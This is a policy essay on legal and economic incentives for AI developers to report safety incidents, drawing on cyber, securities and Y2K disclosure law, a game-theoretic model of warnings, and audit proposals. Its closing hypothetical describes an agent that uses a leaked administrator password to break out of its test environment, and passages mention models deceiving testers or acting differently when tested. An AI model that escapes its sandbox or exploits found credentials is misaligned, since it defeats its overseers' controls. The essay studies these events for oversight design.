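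Congress responded in 2022 with the Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act (CIRCIA). Companies that run essential services will have to report a substantial cyber incident to CISA within 72 hours and a ransom payment within 24 hours, according to SC Media's *CISA to finalize critical infrastructure cyber incident reporting rule in September* (2026). Congress thus concluded that protection alone did not bring in enough reports, but it kept the protection and in some ways expanded it.

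| | 2015 act | CIRCIA |
|---|---|---|
| Must companies report? | No | Yes, once the final rule takes effect |
| Lawsuits over the submission itself | Barred | Barred |
| Lawsuits over the attack | Allowed | Allowed |
| Use of the submission as evidence in a lawsuit | No new bar | Barred, along with drafts and other records that exist only to prepare it |
| Public-records requests | Barred | Barred |
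| Use by regulators | Barred against lawful activities | Mostly barred if the report is their only source |

CIRCIA bars only lawsuits "solely based on the submission" of a report, so a customer whose data hackers stole can still sue. The customer can also demand the company's ordinary records of the attack, because the law's ban on use as evidence covers only the report and documents the company created to produce it. This protection resembles the narrow privilege described in the section on safe harbors, which takes little away from victims.

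CIRCIA also gives companies less protection when CISA has to subpoena their information. If a company fails to report, CISA can request information and then issue a subpoena. It may pass what it learns from the subpoena to regulators or prosecutors, who can act on it. A company that reports on time avoids that risk, and the same protection covers voluntary reports of incidents below the threshold. An AI law could copy this by requiring reports of serious incidents and protecting voluntary reports of near misses equally, although developers would still need a reason to file voluntary reports.

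None of this has been tried yet, because the duty to report depends on a final rule from CISA. The agency missed its legal deadline and then aimed to finish by September 2026. Mascellino (2026), in *CISA Expands Incident Reporting Form While CIRCIA Mandate Waits*, reports that, as of November 10, the rule was awaiting White House review. CISA has added questions about attackers' methods to its existing incident form, which should provide some of the background the automated system lacks. Companies that CIRCIA will cover can still choose whether to report under it, more than four years after Congress voted to make reporting compulsory.

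### Protecting forecasts

Securities law offers a more direct test of whether legal protection leads companies to disclose more, because researchers can count companies' public statements before and after the law changes. In the early 1990s, a technology company that predicted strong sales and then missed its target could expect shareholders to sue. Many executives said this made them reluctant to publish forecasts.

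The Private Securities Litigation Reform Act of 1995 created a safe harbor for "forward-looking statements", such as sales forecasts and business plans. It protects a company in either of two situations:

- the company identified the statement as a forecast and gave meaningful warnings about important factors that could make it wrong;
- the shareholders can't prove that the person who made the statement knew it was false.

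Many courts treat these as separate routes to protection, so adequate warnings may protect even a forecast the company did not believe. The safe harbor applies to private lawsuits but not to cases the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) brings. It also excludes statements made in an initial public offering, when a company first sells shares to the public.

For an AI developer, "we expect our monitoring to catch most misuse" might qualify as a forward-looking statement. The safe harbor would not cover statements about what has already happened, such as "we tested the model and found no way around its safeguards" or the facts in a near-miss report.

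Johnson, Kasznik and Nelson (2001), in *The Impact of Securities Litigation Reform on the Disclosure of Forward-Looking Information by High Technology Firms*, examined 523 companies that made computer hardware, software or drugs. In the first year after the Private Securities Litigation Reform Act of 1995, more of these companies issued forecasts of earnings and sales, and the average number of forecasts rose.

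The study supports the idea that fear of lawsuits had discouraged companies from issuing forecasts. But it compares two periods, and technology companies were growing quickly in the mid-1990s, with more investors and analysts asking for forecasts. The 1995 act also made shareholder lawsuits harder in other ways, for example by requiring more detailed allegations at the start of a case. The safe harbor may therefore account for only part of the increase.

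Later research avoids some of these problems by using laws that took effect in different states at different times. Between 1989 and 2005, 23 states made it harder for shareholders to sue directors on a company's behalf. *Shareholder Litigation and Corporate Disclosure* (Bourveau, Lou and Wang, 2018) found that companies subject to these laws issued more earnings forecasts, made more voluntary filings and wrote longer discussions of their results. The effect was stronger among companies that had faced a higher risk of such lawsuits.

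Being sued also seems to make companies disclose less. In *Shareholder Litigation and Changes in Disclosure Behavior*, Rogers and Van Buskirk (2009) studied companies involved in 827 class actions over their disclosures. The companies provided less information after the lawsuits, although one might expect them to become more open in order to avoid another case.

### When the threat of lawsuits makes companies speak

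The threat of a lawsuit can also encourage disclosure, particularly of bad news. Suppose a company's earlier statements have left its shares $5 too expensive, and investors buy one million shares a week. If the company corrects the error after one week, those buyers have lost $5 million. If it waits 12 weeks, they have lost $60 million. Buyers can sue for these losses, so the company has a reason to disclose the error early.

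Consistent with this reasoning, Skinner (1994) found in *Why Firms Voluntarily Disclose Bad News* that companies gave an early warning before about 25% of quarterly results with large negative surprises, but before fewer than 10% of other results.

A comparison of Canada and the United States suggests that lawsuits affect both how much companies disclose and whether they disclose good or bad news. Canadian companies face fewer shareholder lawsuits than American ones. In *The Effect of Legal Environment on Voluntary Disclosure* (2002), Baginski, Hassell and Kimbrough found that Canadian managers issued earnings forecasts more often. But American managers were relatively more likely to issue them when earnings fell, while Canadian managers were relatively more likely to do so when earnings rose. The two countries differ in other ways too, so lawsuits may not explain these patterns.

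The clearest evidence against broad protection comes from a 1999 federal appeals court ruling that made shareholder lawsuits harder to win in nine western US states. In *Litigation Risk and Voluntary Disclosure*, Houston, Lin and colleagues (2019) compared companies in those states with companies elsewhere. The western companies responded to the lower risk by issuing fewer earnings forecasts, and the drop was largest for forecasts of bad news.

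These results are easier to reconcile with those of Johnson, Kasznik and Nelson if companies are sued sometimes for what they disclose and sometimes for what they withhold. The 1995 safe harbor targeted lawsuits over forecasts that turned out wrong, while the 1999 ruling also made it easier to get away with hiding bad news. This distinction doesn't fully explain the conflicting results, because the 1995 act also weakened lawsuits in general, and the state laws that Bourveau, Lou and Wang studied did not target forecasts.

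For AI, the distinction suggests protecting developers that report a flaw while keeping those that knew about one and said nothing fully liable. A law that shielded both groups would make reporting less risky but would also remove a reason to do it. SB 3444 came close to doing that, since a developer could keep its protection without disclosing incidents.

The conditions attached to legal protection can also encourage disclosure. The 1995 safe harbor rewards meaningful warnings, which gave companies a reason to list the risks to their business. Nelson and Pritchard (2016), in *Carrot or Stick?*, found that companies at greater risk of lawsuits listed more of these risk factors, revised them more from year to year and described them in more readable language. The gap narrowed after the SEC made risk factors compulsory in annual reports in 2005, because companies at lower risk of lawsuits improved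 their disclosures.

The offer of protection therefore worked best on companies that expected to need it. An AI developer that expects to win its lawsuits is like the companies that put little effort into disclosure until the SEC required it. Risk factors are also an imperfect model for safety disclosure, because they describe dangers to investors. A developer can warn that its models "may cause harm" and that this could damage its reputation, without revealing that an agent nearly escaped last month.

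### The Year 2000 act

In October 1998, Congress gave companies temporary legal protection for sharing information about the Year 2000 problem, the risk that many programs storing years as two digits would fail when 1999 ended. Companies needed to know whether their suppliers' systems would work, but suppliers feared lawsuits if their answers proved wrong. The Year 2000 Information and Readiness Disclosure Act made it much harder to sue over an honest mistake in such an answer. It also limited the use of some statements as evidence and exempted the exchange of information about fixes from antitrust law. It did not protect companies from liability for products that failed.

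Any increase in disclosure after October 1998 could also have come from other strong pressures on companies. Their customers were demanding answers, every company faced the same fixed deadline, and the SEC had told public companies two months earlier what they had to disclose about the problem. AI developers face no comparable deadline, and their customers can't ask about near misses they don't know about.

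### What AI developers tell one another

The largest American AI developers already share some safety information through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group that Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded in 2023. Amazon and Meta joined the next year. In March 2025 the Forum announced that all its members had signed an agreement to share information about vulnerabilities in AI models and their safeguards, threats such as attempts to steal or manipulate a model, and capabilities that could cause large-scale harm.

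The agreement could cover many near misses. If Matrix were a member and found a way to get around its model's safeguards, it could warn other members before criminals discovered it. But the warnings go only to members, so the public can't tell how many there are or whether they include the most embarrassing failures.

Members do share information that protects their own business. Bloomberg reported in April 2026 that Anthropic, Google and OpenAI were using the Forum to exchange warnings about Chinese companies that copied their models by training on the models' answers. Each company loses money from such copying and can use the others' warnings to detect it. Even so, Bloomberg found that uncertainty about antitrust law limited what the companies shared.

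Antitrust law is a more serious obstacle to sharing some kinds of information than others. In 2014 the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission announced that properly designed sharing of information about cyber threats was unlikely to break antitrust law, because technical warnings reveal little about prices or business plans. The 2015 act then added an antitrust exemption, which probably covers a good deal of AI security information, such as the address of a hacker's server or a method of stealing model weights. The exemption is a poor fit for safety findings that have little to do with cybersecurity, such as a test showing that a model can help someone make a pathogen, or evidence that a model behaves differently when it detects a test.

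The act also does not protect exchanges about "future competitive planning". Matrix could tell its rivals how an agent broke out of a test environment. But if it added that it would delay its next model by three months to fix the problem, and asked them to do the same, it could face an antitrust claim. News of the delay might be the most useful part of the message for safety, but it would also help companies restrict competition. An AI exemption would have to state whether developers may discuss such delays, and under what supervision.

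The White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025 called on DHS to set up an AI Information Sharing and Analysis Center, working with the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation and the national cyber director. The center would mainly spread warnings about AI-related security threats among companies that run critical infrastructure. Those companies need to know, for example, if attackers are using a new model to find flaws in power grid software. A report that a developer's unreleased model deceived its testers would be less useful to them than to other developers.

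A center of this kind could end up like the automated system, with many recipients and few contributors. A federal agency running it under the 2015 act would have no authority to limit its warnings to developers that supplied their own. A private body such as the Frontier Model Forum could set that condition for its members, since the restriction applies only to federal agencies. Congress could also write a different rule for AI, but extending the 2015 act unchanged would keep the restriction.

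## Could rewarding safety warnings speed up rival developers?

On April 7, 2026, Anthropic warned that an unreleased model, Claude Mythos Preview, could find and exploit serious flaws in every major operating system and web browser. The company withheld the model from the public and gave about 50 organizations access so that they could fix their software first. Competitors also learned from the warning that Anthropic had made a large technical advance. If such news makes a rival rush its next model, a government that rewards safety warnings may also speed up rival development.

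*When Safety Warnings Accelerate Rivals* (Ding, 2026) models this problem with one developer and one rival. In the model, unrewarded warnings make an accident less likely. A small reward can reduce the risk further, but a large one can leave it higher than if nobody could warn.

### What the rival learns

A developer testing its model sometimes finds proof of a dangerous capability. If the developer publishes a warning, defenders can act, for example by patching software. The warning doesn't directly reveal how advanced the developer's research is, but a rival can guess from it, because advanced projects produce dangerous findings more often.

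| Symbol | Meaning | Value in Ding's example |
|---|---|---|
| *q* | Chance that a developer with proof of a hazard is advanced | 70% |
| *k* | Developer's cost of preparing a warning | Anywhere from 0 to 12 |
| *s* | Subsidy for a warning | Varies |
| *b* | Developer's total gain from a warning, before costs | 0.75 + *s* |
| *K* | Developer's loss if the rival accelerates | 3 if advanced, 1 if not |
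| *x* | Chance that a warning makes the rival accelerate | Depends on *b* |
| *σ* | Fall in the chance of an accident when defenders act | 3 percentage points |
| *d* | Rise in that chance when the rival accelerates despite the hazard | 4 percentage points |
| *L* | Developer's own loss in an accident | 25 |

The money values are in arbitrary units. The developer gains 0.75 from a safer world because its chance of losing 25 falls by 3 percentage points.

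After a warning, the rival can keep to its planned pace or accelerate, perhaps by bringing forward a training run. Accelerating earns it 10 if the developer is advanced and nothing otherwise, because only in the first case can the rival still catch up and compete for the market. In both cases, accelerating costs 3, plus another 3 in expected accident losses now that the hazard is confirmed. The rival therefore gains 4 if the developer is advanced and loses 6 if not, so it can expect a net gain from accelerating only if the chance that the developer is advanced exceeds 60%.

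If every developer with proof of a hazard gave a warning, 70% of them would be advanced and the rival would always accelerate. But advanced developers have more to lose, so they stay silent more often. Suppose a warning brings a total gain *b* of 4 and costs 3 to prepare, and the rival accelerates after 61% of warnings. The developer gains 1 before any competitive loss. An advanced developer expects to lose 1.8 to the rival, so it stays silent, while a less advanced developer with the same evidence expects to lose only 0.6, so it warns. In the older theory of disclosure, companies with good news are the keenest to publish it, but here a developer wants to hide the good news that it is advanced.

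The 61% comes from the two sides reacting to each other. If the rival accelerated after every warning, many advanced developers would stay silent. Only 44% of warnings would then come from advanced developers, and accelerating would lose money. If the rival never accelerated, both kinds of developer would warn equally often, and accelerating would be profitable. When the rival accelerates after 61% of warnings, exactly 60% of warnings come from advanced developers, and the rival has no reason to change its behavior.

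### How much reward is too much

The next table applies Ding's example to 1,000 projects, of which 200 find proof of a hazard. Without any warnings, the chance of an accident is 3.6%.

| Subsidy | Warnings | Chance that a warning triggers acceleration | Accelerations | Change in accident risk, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8 | 11% | 1 | −0.0202 |
| 1.725 | 26 | 37.5% | 10 | −0.0394 |
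| 3.25 | 42 | 61% | 26 | −0.0244 |
| 6.25 | 77 | 100% | 77 | +0.0767 |

A larger subsidy persuades more of the advanced developers to warn. This gives the rival more reason to accelerate, which in turn deters some of them from warning. The number of warnings still rises, and each is more likely to trigger acceleration, but the share from advanced developers stays at 60% until the rival accelerates every time. A government that examined only the published warnings would see more of them, all genuine and from the same mix of developers, and could miss that the race had sped up. Ding also considers a rival whose cost of accelerating is unknown. In that version, the mix shifts slightly as the subsidy rises, but the race still speeds up.

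In the example, each warning lowers the chance of an accident by 3 points through defenders' work, and each acceleration raises it by 4. A warning therefore helps on balance if the chance that it triggers acceleration is below 75%. Any subsidy above 4.2 pushes the chance of acceleration above 75%.

In the model, unrewarded warnings always help. The developer gains from them only through a lower chance of an accident that would hurt it too. Because it has to pay for the warning and may lose ground to its rival, it warns only if it expects the warning to reduce the risk. Subsidies, publicity and safe harbors weaken that logic because the developer may warn for the reward instead. Even unrewarded warnings are not guaranteed to help if they protect the developer's own customers while the rival's faster development endangers other people.

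But only 8 of the 200 developers with proof of a hazard give a warning without a reward. The model also allows a second outcome without a subsidy, in which everyone stays silent because the rival would take any warning as a sign of a lead. Ding argues that this silence is unstable, since less advanced developers have the most to gain by breaking it. In the example, a subsidy above 0.25 rules this outcome out.

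The subsidy that minimizes accident risk is

*s*\* = *σ* × (*b*† ÷ 2*d* − *L*), or zero if that is negative

where *b*† is the total gain from warning at which the rival starts to accelerate every time. It is 6.6 in the example, so the best subsidy is 0.03 × (6.6 ÷ 0.08 − 25), or 1.725.

In the formula, the number of warnings rises in proportion to *b*, while the safety benefit of each warning falls steadily and reaches zero when *b* is 4.95. The total benefit is therefore largest when *b* is half that, or 2.475. The developer already gains 0.75 from the lower accident risk, so the subsidy needs to supply the other 1.725.

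The best subsidy is larger when defenders can do more with a warning (*σ*) or when the rival is harder to provoke (*b*†). It is smaller when acceleration is more dangerous (*d*) or when the developer would lose more in an accident (*L*). If the developer stood to lose 140 instead of 25, and nothing else changed, the best subsidy would be zero.

Nobody has measured these quantities for real AI developers, so a government couldn't use the formula to set a payment. But the formula gives some reason to start small. In the example, the best subsidy cuts the chance of an accident only from 3.6% to about 3.56%, and the largest one in the table raises it by nearly twice as much as the best one lowers it.

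### A channel the rival can't see

Ding adds a confidential channel to the example with the 3.25 subsidy and keeps the subsidy the same for either kind of report. A confidential report reaches fewer defenders, so it lowers the chance of an accident by 2 points instead of 3.

Of the 200 developers with proof of a hazard, 49 now warn publicly and 14 report confidentially. The rival accelerates after about 8% of public warnings, down from 61%, or about 4 times instead of 26. Accident risk falls by 0.1593 points, more than six times the reduction without the confidential channel. If developers could report only confidentially, the rival would never accelerate, but accident risk would fall by 0.125 points because fewer defenders would hear of each hazard.

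The improvement comes from letting advanced developers report confidentially. A confidential report is worth 0.25 less to them than a public warning, but they lose 3 if a public warning leads the rival to accelerate. If more than one public warning in 12 (the 8% figure) triggered acceleration, all advanced developers would report confidentially. Public warnings would then come only from less advanced developers, and the rival would stop accelerating in response.

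The rewards for public warnings and confidential reports must be similar. If the government paid 3.25 for a public warning, developers would start to file confidential reports only when those paid about 1.7. Tax credits that require publication, such as the one Americans for Responsible Innovation proposed, reward only public warnings. Equal payments give developers no added reason to choose one channel over the other, so even a large subsidy can't make the warnings harmful on balance.

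In *Coordinated Disclosure of Dual-Use Capabilities* (2024), O'Brien, Ee and colleagues proposed a confidential reporting system after interviewing 66 experts. Developers, outside testers and others would report dangerous capabilities to a coordinator, preferably a US government office, which would pass important reports to "defenders" who could reduce the danger. The aim was to give defenders as much time as possible before attackers learned of a capability or got access to it.

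One of their hypothetical cases closely resembles Mythos. A developer discovers partway through training that its model has become much better at hacking critical infrastructure. The developer tells the coordinator, and federal agencies use the model to find and fix flaws. A year later, a hostile country builds a similar model and attacks, with little effect.

The experts said companies worried that a report to the government could leak and expose trade secrets or damage their reputation. O'Brien and colleagues would therefore exempt trade secrets from public-records requests and keep the most valuable technical details out of the reports. They also suggest a limited antitrust safe harbor so that companies can share some safety information with each other.

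The defenders who receive safety warnings include other AI companies. A rival may need a warning to check whether its own model has the same dangerous ability, but the coordinator could also be warning a company that might speed up its own development in response. Anthropic faced a similar overlap with Mythos Preview. According to its *Project Glasswing* (2026), the first organizations to receive the model included Google, which trains competing models.

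In Ding's model, only advanced developers report confidentially, so a rival that saw a leaked report would know it was behind and would certainly accelerate. If confidential reports in the example had a 10% chance of leaking, the chance that a public warning triggered acceleration would rise from 8% to 18%, and the cut in accident risk would shrink from 0.159 to about 0.127 points. That is still five times the cut without a confidential channel, so the channel can be worthwhile even if it sometimes leaks.

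### Did the Mythos warning speed up OpenAI?

Ding cautions that public records can't show whether Anthropic's warning changed OpenAI's schedule. OpenAI released GPT-5.5 on April 23, 16 days after the warning. That is too little time to plan and train such a model, though a company could move up a release date in that time.

The UK government's AI Security Institute soon found that GPT-5.5 and Mythos had similar hacking abilities. According to Axios' *OpenAI isn't far behind Mythos' hacking powers* (2026), GPT-5.5 completed a simulated 32-step attack on a company in two of ten attempts, and Mythos in three. Defenders had a head start of weeks, compared with a year in O'Brien and colleagues' scenario. But The Decoder reports that the institute sees hacking ability as a by-product of general progress in areas such as programming. If so, GPT-5.5 might have reached that level even if Anthropic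 had given no warning.

A week after the warning, OpenAI also expanded its program that gives security professionals access to its cyber models, and in May it offered them a less restricted version of GPT-5.5. Ding would not count these steps as acceleration, because they help defenders and don't bring forward riskier research.

Rivals had also heard about Mythos before the official warning. On March 26, Fortune (2026) reported on a draft announcement that Anthropic had left in a publicly searchable data store, and the company confirmed that the model was "a step change", so any reaction by OpenAI could have begun then.

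An episode in mathematics gives better evidence that a developer responds to signs of a competitor's progress. OpenAI explains in *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) that on September 1 it heard rumors that others had solved two famous open problems. It immediately set a new internal model to work on the remaining ones and had a solution to one by September 5. The rumors turned out to be about work by an Anthropic employee and a university professor. OpenAI was also encouraged by its new model's performance. And it was redirecting a model it already had, which is less dangerous than rushing to train the next one.

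The defensive benefits of the Mythos warning are easier to document. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) reported that by June 2 the company's partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws, and that it was adding about 150 organizations. The warning may also have hurt Anthropic politically, an effect Ding's model leaves out. Axios' *White House quiet on OpenAI's Mythos-like model* (2026) reported that when OpenAI released a comparable cyber model in June, it met much less political resistance than Anthropic had, though the reason was unclear.

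### When warnings are less tidy

Ding assumes that a warning proves the hazard and reveals nothing else, but Anthropic could at first prove only part of its claim. In *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities*, Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026) withheld details of more than 99% of the flaws because they were still unfixed, and acknowledged that this made some claims hard to check. They published digital fingerprints of some of the hidden evidence so that outsiders could later confirm Anthropic had it at the time. The AI Security Institute tested the model independently and found it better at hacking than earlier models but unable to attack well-defended networks reliably, according to Help Net Security's *Testing reveals Claude Mythos's offensive capabilities and limits*.

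Doubts about the evidence of danger can make rivals more likely to accelerate. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called Anthropic's presentation of Mythos "fear-based marketing". In Ding's example, a rival that believed in the technical advance but dismissed the danger would ignore the added accident losses. It would accelerate if it saw more than a 30% chance that the developer was advanced, while a rival that accepted the danger would need to see more than a 60% chance. Paying for unproven warnings would also encourage developers to exaggerate.

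Rivals could also learn more from the Mythos announcement than they could in Ding's model. Carlini and colleagues reported that Mythos turned flaws in the Firefox browser into working attacks 181 times, while Anthropic's previous model did so twice in several hundred attempts. Rivals didn't have to infer Anthropic's progress from the warning, because the scores were published with it. The post also described the researchers' simple method. They gave copies of Mythos a program's code, pointed each copy at a different file, and asked it to find a vulnerability. Both competitors and defenders could copy this method.

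O'Brien and colleagues would keep a model's architecture, training data and training methods out of reports. But the reports would still include test results and the amount of computing power used in training, and a rival could learn a good deal from these about the developer's lead. The coordinator would have to remove these details before passing a report to other companies.

Anthropic also has more than one rival. By June, Chinese and Japanese developers were catching up faster than intelligence agencies had expected, according to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026). With more rivals, a warning is more likely to provoke at least one of them, so the subsidy that can safely be offered is probably smaller. The argument for unrewarded warnings should still hold, because a developer that shares in the accident risk would consider every rival's likely response before speaking. A warning can't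 accelerate a rival that is already moving as fast as it can, and it might even persuade a rival to slow down if the developer's lead looks too large to overcome.

The danger also depends on what the developer reports. A new hacking ability is a sign of technical progress, but almost any developer could have a safeguard break or an agent escape through a password left in a test file. In Ding's model, a rival doesn't accelerate if the hazard reveals nothing about the developer's progress. A government could therefore reward reports of ordinary safety failures more generously than announcements of dangerous new capabilities.

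## How could a scheme reward useful disclosure and not paperwork?

If a government pays for safety reports, developers will submit whatever its rules accept. Companies mostly used the EPA's Audit Policy to report missing paperwork. To do better, an AI scheme would need careful rules about what qualifies and a way to discover what developers leave out.

### Which events and tests qualify

Kolt and colleagues want developers to report harms, near misses, safety evaluation results, evidence of dangerous capabilities and failures of their own safety procedures. This list includes most of what current state laws leave voluntary. But it sets no minimum level of seriousness, so a developer that earned money for each report could submit many reports of harmless glitches.

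Companies that pay outsiders to find flaws already have to screen out trivial reports. OpenAI (2026) opened a program in March for safety flaws in its products. It accepts an attack that hijacks an AI agent only if it works at least half the time. For other harmful behavior by agents, the report must show plausible and material harm. The program excludes tricks that merely make a model use rude language or repeat information easily found with a search engine.

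A government could copy the material harm test. The 50% rule would work less well, because an agent that escapes its test environment once in 100 runs could be a serious danger if customers run it millions of times.

The rules should also stop developers from splitting one failure into many reports to earn more rewards. If a forgotten password lets agents out of 40 test environments, Matrix, the imaginary developer from earlier sections, should earn one reward for the shared cause. Rewarding accepted reports instead of research spending would remove the incentive to relabel other expenses as research.

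As with the research grants described earlier, developers should commit, before running an evaluation, to reporting its result. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026), a proposal for independent checks on frontier developers, suggests that auditors register each test's questions, measurements and criteria for success before anyone sees a result. A government could make registration a condition of payment. Matrix would register a test of whether its model helps users make pathogens, and would get the reward only if it reported the result, good or bad. Matrix could still avoid registering the tests it feared most, so the government might need to require every participant to run certain tests.

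### Who sees a report

Under Kolt and colleagues' plan, only governments would see sensitive training details. Independent experts would see much the same information as participating developers. An incident report would describe the dangerous behavior but leave out the model's architecture, training methods, data and computing power.

Rivals would still see evidence of dangerous new capabilities. To avoid speeding up their work, a scheme could send that evidence only to the government and to defenders who can act on it.

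Kolt and colleagues also want the government body that receives reports to have legal authority to respond to them. That could discourage reporting. Pilots were more willing to confide in NASA, which couldn't punish them, than in the FAA. One solution is for an office with no power to fine anyone to receive reports and send out warnings, while a separate regulator enforces the law using evidence it gathers itself.

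Kolt and colleagues would remove developers' names from some damaging reports before sharing them, although this won't always hide who sent them. They don't settle the timing of reports, including whether governments should receive them before other developers do.

### What a developer gains and can lose

Kolt and colleagues suggest that developers pay a deposit when they join and get it back in installments if they participate in good faith. Unlike with the refundable deposit described earlier, a developer could report a serious problem and still recover its money. But the deposit becomes a weaker incentive as the government returns it. If Matrix pays $12 million and recovers $1 million a month, it has only $1 million left to lose in the last month. The government could hold back half until an auditor has checked the year's reports.

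They also propose a safe harbor from liability that arises from taking part in the reporting system, but they do not specify its exclusions or what evidence courts could use.

Brundage and colleagues describe a scheme closer to EPA's, in which a company finds a violation through systematic auditing, reports it promptly and corrects it. The company then receives a lower penalty or immunity, except in certain serious or bad-faith cases. But this scheme appears only in their glossary, as a definition. They recommend protecting auditors and researchers, and they warn against giving developers a broad liability shield in exchange for shallow audits. They think the case for a shield is strongest when users deliberately misuse a model in ways that even the best safeguards could not plausibly prevent.

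A scheme would probably exclude intentional or reckless conduct, late reports and repeated failures, but these exclusions could deter companies from filing the most important reports. If a court could decide three years later that a near miss showed recklessness, and that decision let victims use Matrix's report against it, the company's lawyers would advise silence in the most serious cases. The law could avoid this by making recklessness disqualify a company only from payments and reduced fines. Any timely and truthful report would then stay out of evidence, however badly the company had behaved.

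The exclusion for repeated failures should take the reward away from a developer that never made the repair it promised, but not from one that finds a new problem because it improved its monitoring.

Kolt and colleagues recommend legal sanctions for developers that file false reports through negligence or dishonesty. The penalty has to reflect the chance of getting caught. If Matrix saves $2 million by leaving out an embarrassing fact and has a one-in-four chance of getting caught, only a penalty above $8 million makes the omission unprofitable. But developers should be able to correct honest mistakes without a penalty, because staff write the first report before they fully understand what happened.

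### How auditors could find missing reports

An auditor with access to a developer's internal logs could check whether its reports were complete. Suppose Matrix runs 10,000 agent tests in a year and fails to report 30 near misses. An auditor who reads the logs of 500 randomly chosen tests has about a 79% chance of finding at least one of them. If Matrix hides only one near miss, the chance falls to 5%. Random sampling can therefore detect habitual concealment, but it would probably miss a single hidden incident, even a serious one.

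Brundage and colleagues suggest several other checks. Auditors could compare what the company publishes with its private documents, such as incident records, meeting notes and decision logs. They could also examine how the company used its computing power, since a large training run missing from the documents would need an explanation. Employees could report omissions through a protected channel, perhaps for a bounty. If a company refused access without a good reason, auditors would draw an unfavorable conclusion, as Milgrom's skeptical customer does when a salesman says nothing.

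Their proposal has four levels of audit, with rough cost estimates:

| Level | Time and cost | Ability to detect withheld information |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Usually a few weeks; $300,000 to $600,000 | Very limited, because auditors mostly take the company's word |
| 2 | Several months; about $1 million or more | Can catch selective reporting of good test results, but assumes the company isn't actively deceiving auditors |
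| 3 | Several years; perhaps several million dollars a year | Can catch most concealment |
| 4 | Continuous; perhaps several million dollars a year | Aims to catch selective disclosure even by a company determined to cheat |

In January 2026, only the first level was in use. Brundage and colleagues thought the third might be possible by early 2027 and the fourth by late 2027, if investment began soon. A reward scheme starting now would probably have to rely on the second level, with whistleblowers helping to expose deliberate deception. The annual audits that Illinois will require from 2028 do not have to cover incident reporting, so the scheme would have to add that requirement.

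Auditors also need to be independent of the companies they check. Even if their fee doesn't depend on the result, they may go easy on a developer that could hire them again. Brundage and colleagues want the industry to move away from developers paying their auditors directly. They also note that financial audits have a weak record of detecting deliberate fraud, despite long experience and detailed standards.

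### Protecting outside researchers

Outside researchers can test a released model without an invitation, but the developer may punish them for it. Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues (2024) found in *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* that leading companies' terms of service prohibited much of this work, including attempts to get around safeguards. They also knew of researchers who had lost their accounts at OpenAI, Anthropic, Inflection and Midjourney.

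One proposal would have companies make two promises. Under a legal safe harbor, a company would not sue good-faith researchers for breaking its terms or for violating hacking and copyright laws. Under a technical safe harbor, it would try not to suspend their accounts, and would offer a transparent appeal if it did. Universities or other trusted organizations could help decide who got access.

In return, researchers would report flaws promptly, avoid harming users or intruding on their privacy, and keep sensitive details confidential for an agreed period, usually 90 days. The company would not be the sole judge of whether a researcher had acted in good faith. The company also couldn't protect anyone from criminal charges, though the US Justice Department announced in 2022 that good-faith security research should not lead to prosecution.

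This safe harbor does not reduce the rights of people harmed by AI, because the developer gives up only its own claims against researchers. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) makes a similar case and notes that more than 350 researchers and advocates signed an open letter supporting the idea in March 2024.

After seeing a draft of the 2024 proposal, OpenAI extended its existing safe harbor to some model safety research, although Longpre and colleagues found its scope unclear. Stanford HAI's *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research* (2025) reported that no major developer offered comprehensive protection.

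In January 2026, HackerOne, which runs programs for reporting security flaws, published a standard safe harbor for AI research (HackerOne, 2026). Companies that adopt it promise not to take legal action over good-faith testing, to waive some of their terms of service, and to support researchers if someone else sues them. The framework is voluntary (CyberScoop, *HackerOne rolls out industry framework to support ‘good faith’ AI research*), and HackerOne's announcement named no company that had adopted it. Two months later, OpenAI launched a public program for reporting safety flaws. It excludes jailbreaks (ways of getting a model to ignore its safeguards), but researchers can apply to occasional private programs that cover some of them.

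Researchers who find a flaw must work out whom to tell. *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compared 12 systems for reporting AI flaws. Their forms had 7 to 53 fields, and only three systems accepted anonymous reports. The paper found little evidence that developers passed reports to competitors, even when those competitors' models might have the same flaw.

FLARE-AI, an open-source tool, lets a researcher fill in one form about a flaw in an AI system already in use and send the report to several developers, security agencies and public databases. Only six fields are compulsory, and the form adds other questions where relevant. The tool's creators don't present it as a way to comply with reporting laws, but a government could use the same kind of form to keep developers' paperwork short.

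Protected outside testing gives developers a stronger reason to report flaws themselves. Suppose Matrix knows a way around the safeguards on a released model. Disclosing the flaw would cost $3 million, but Matrix would lose $15 million if someone else exposed it first. With a 5% chance of exposure, silence costs an average of $750,000, so Matrix says nothing. If protected researchers raise the chance to 40%, silence costs an average of $6 million and Matrix does better by reporting. Rewards and outside testing also reinforce each other, because a $1 million reward lowers the chance of exposure above which reporting pays from 20% to about 13%.

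Outside tests also make a company's silence easier to interpret. If researchers show that an attack works on four companies' models, customers will ask the fifth company about its own. But outsiders can't see what happens to unreleased models, so they wouldn't detect the near miss in the next example.

### One near miss from start to finish

On March 1, Matrix asks an unreleased agent to repair a broken program in an internal test. The agent finds an administrator's password in an old settings file. It uses the password to enter a server outside the test, copies a missing component and finishes the repair. Monitoring software alerts an engineer, who stops the agent before it does any damage. The state laws require an incident report only if the agent also deceived Matrix in the narrow way they describe.

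Matrix belongs to a voluntary federal scheme. By March 4, it sends a one-page report to an office that can't fine anyone. The report covers the task, what the agent did, which control failed, whether the danger is over, and what staff still don't know. It leaves out the model's architecture and training methods. On March 8, the office warns other participating developers to check their test environments for stored passwords, without naming Matrix.

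Matrix repeats the test 200 times, and the agent uses the password in 14 of them. After further training, the agent does not use a dummy password in any of 200 new tests. Matrix sends these results and the relevant logs to the office by March 31. The office replies that the true rate could still be as high as about 1.5%, and asks for 1,000 more tests.

When those tests also go well, the office accepts the report and awards Matrix $800,000. It pays half immediately and holds the rest until the next annual audit. Matrix puts its costs at $600,000: $300,000 for the report and tests, $200,000 for anything competitors learn, and $100,000 for added legal risk. In early June, 90 days after the first report, the office publishes an account of the near miss without the company's name.

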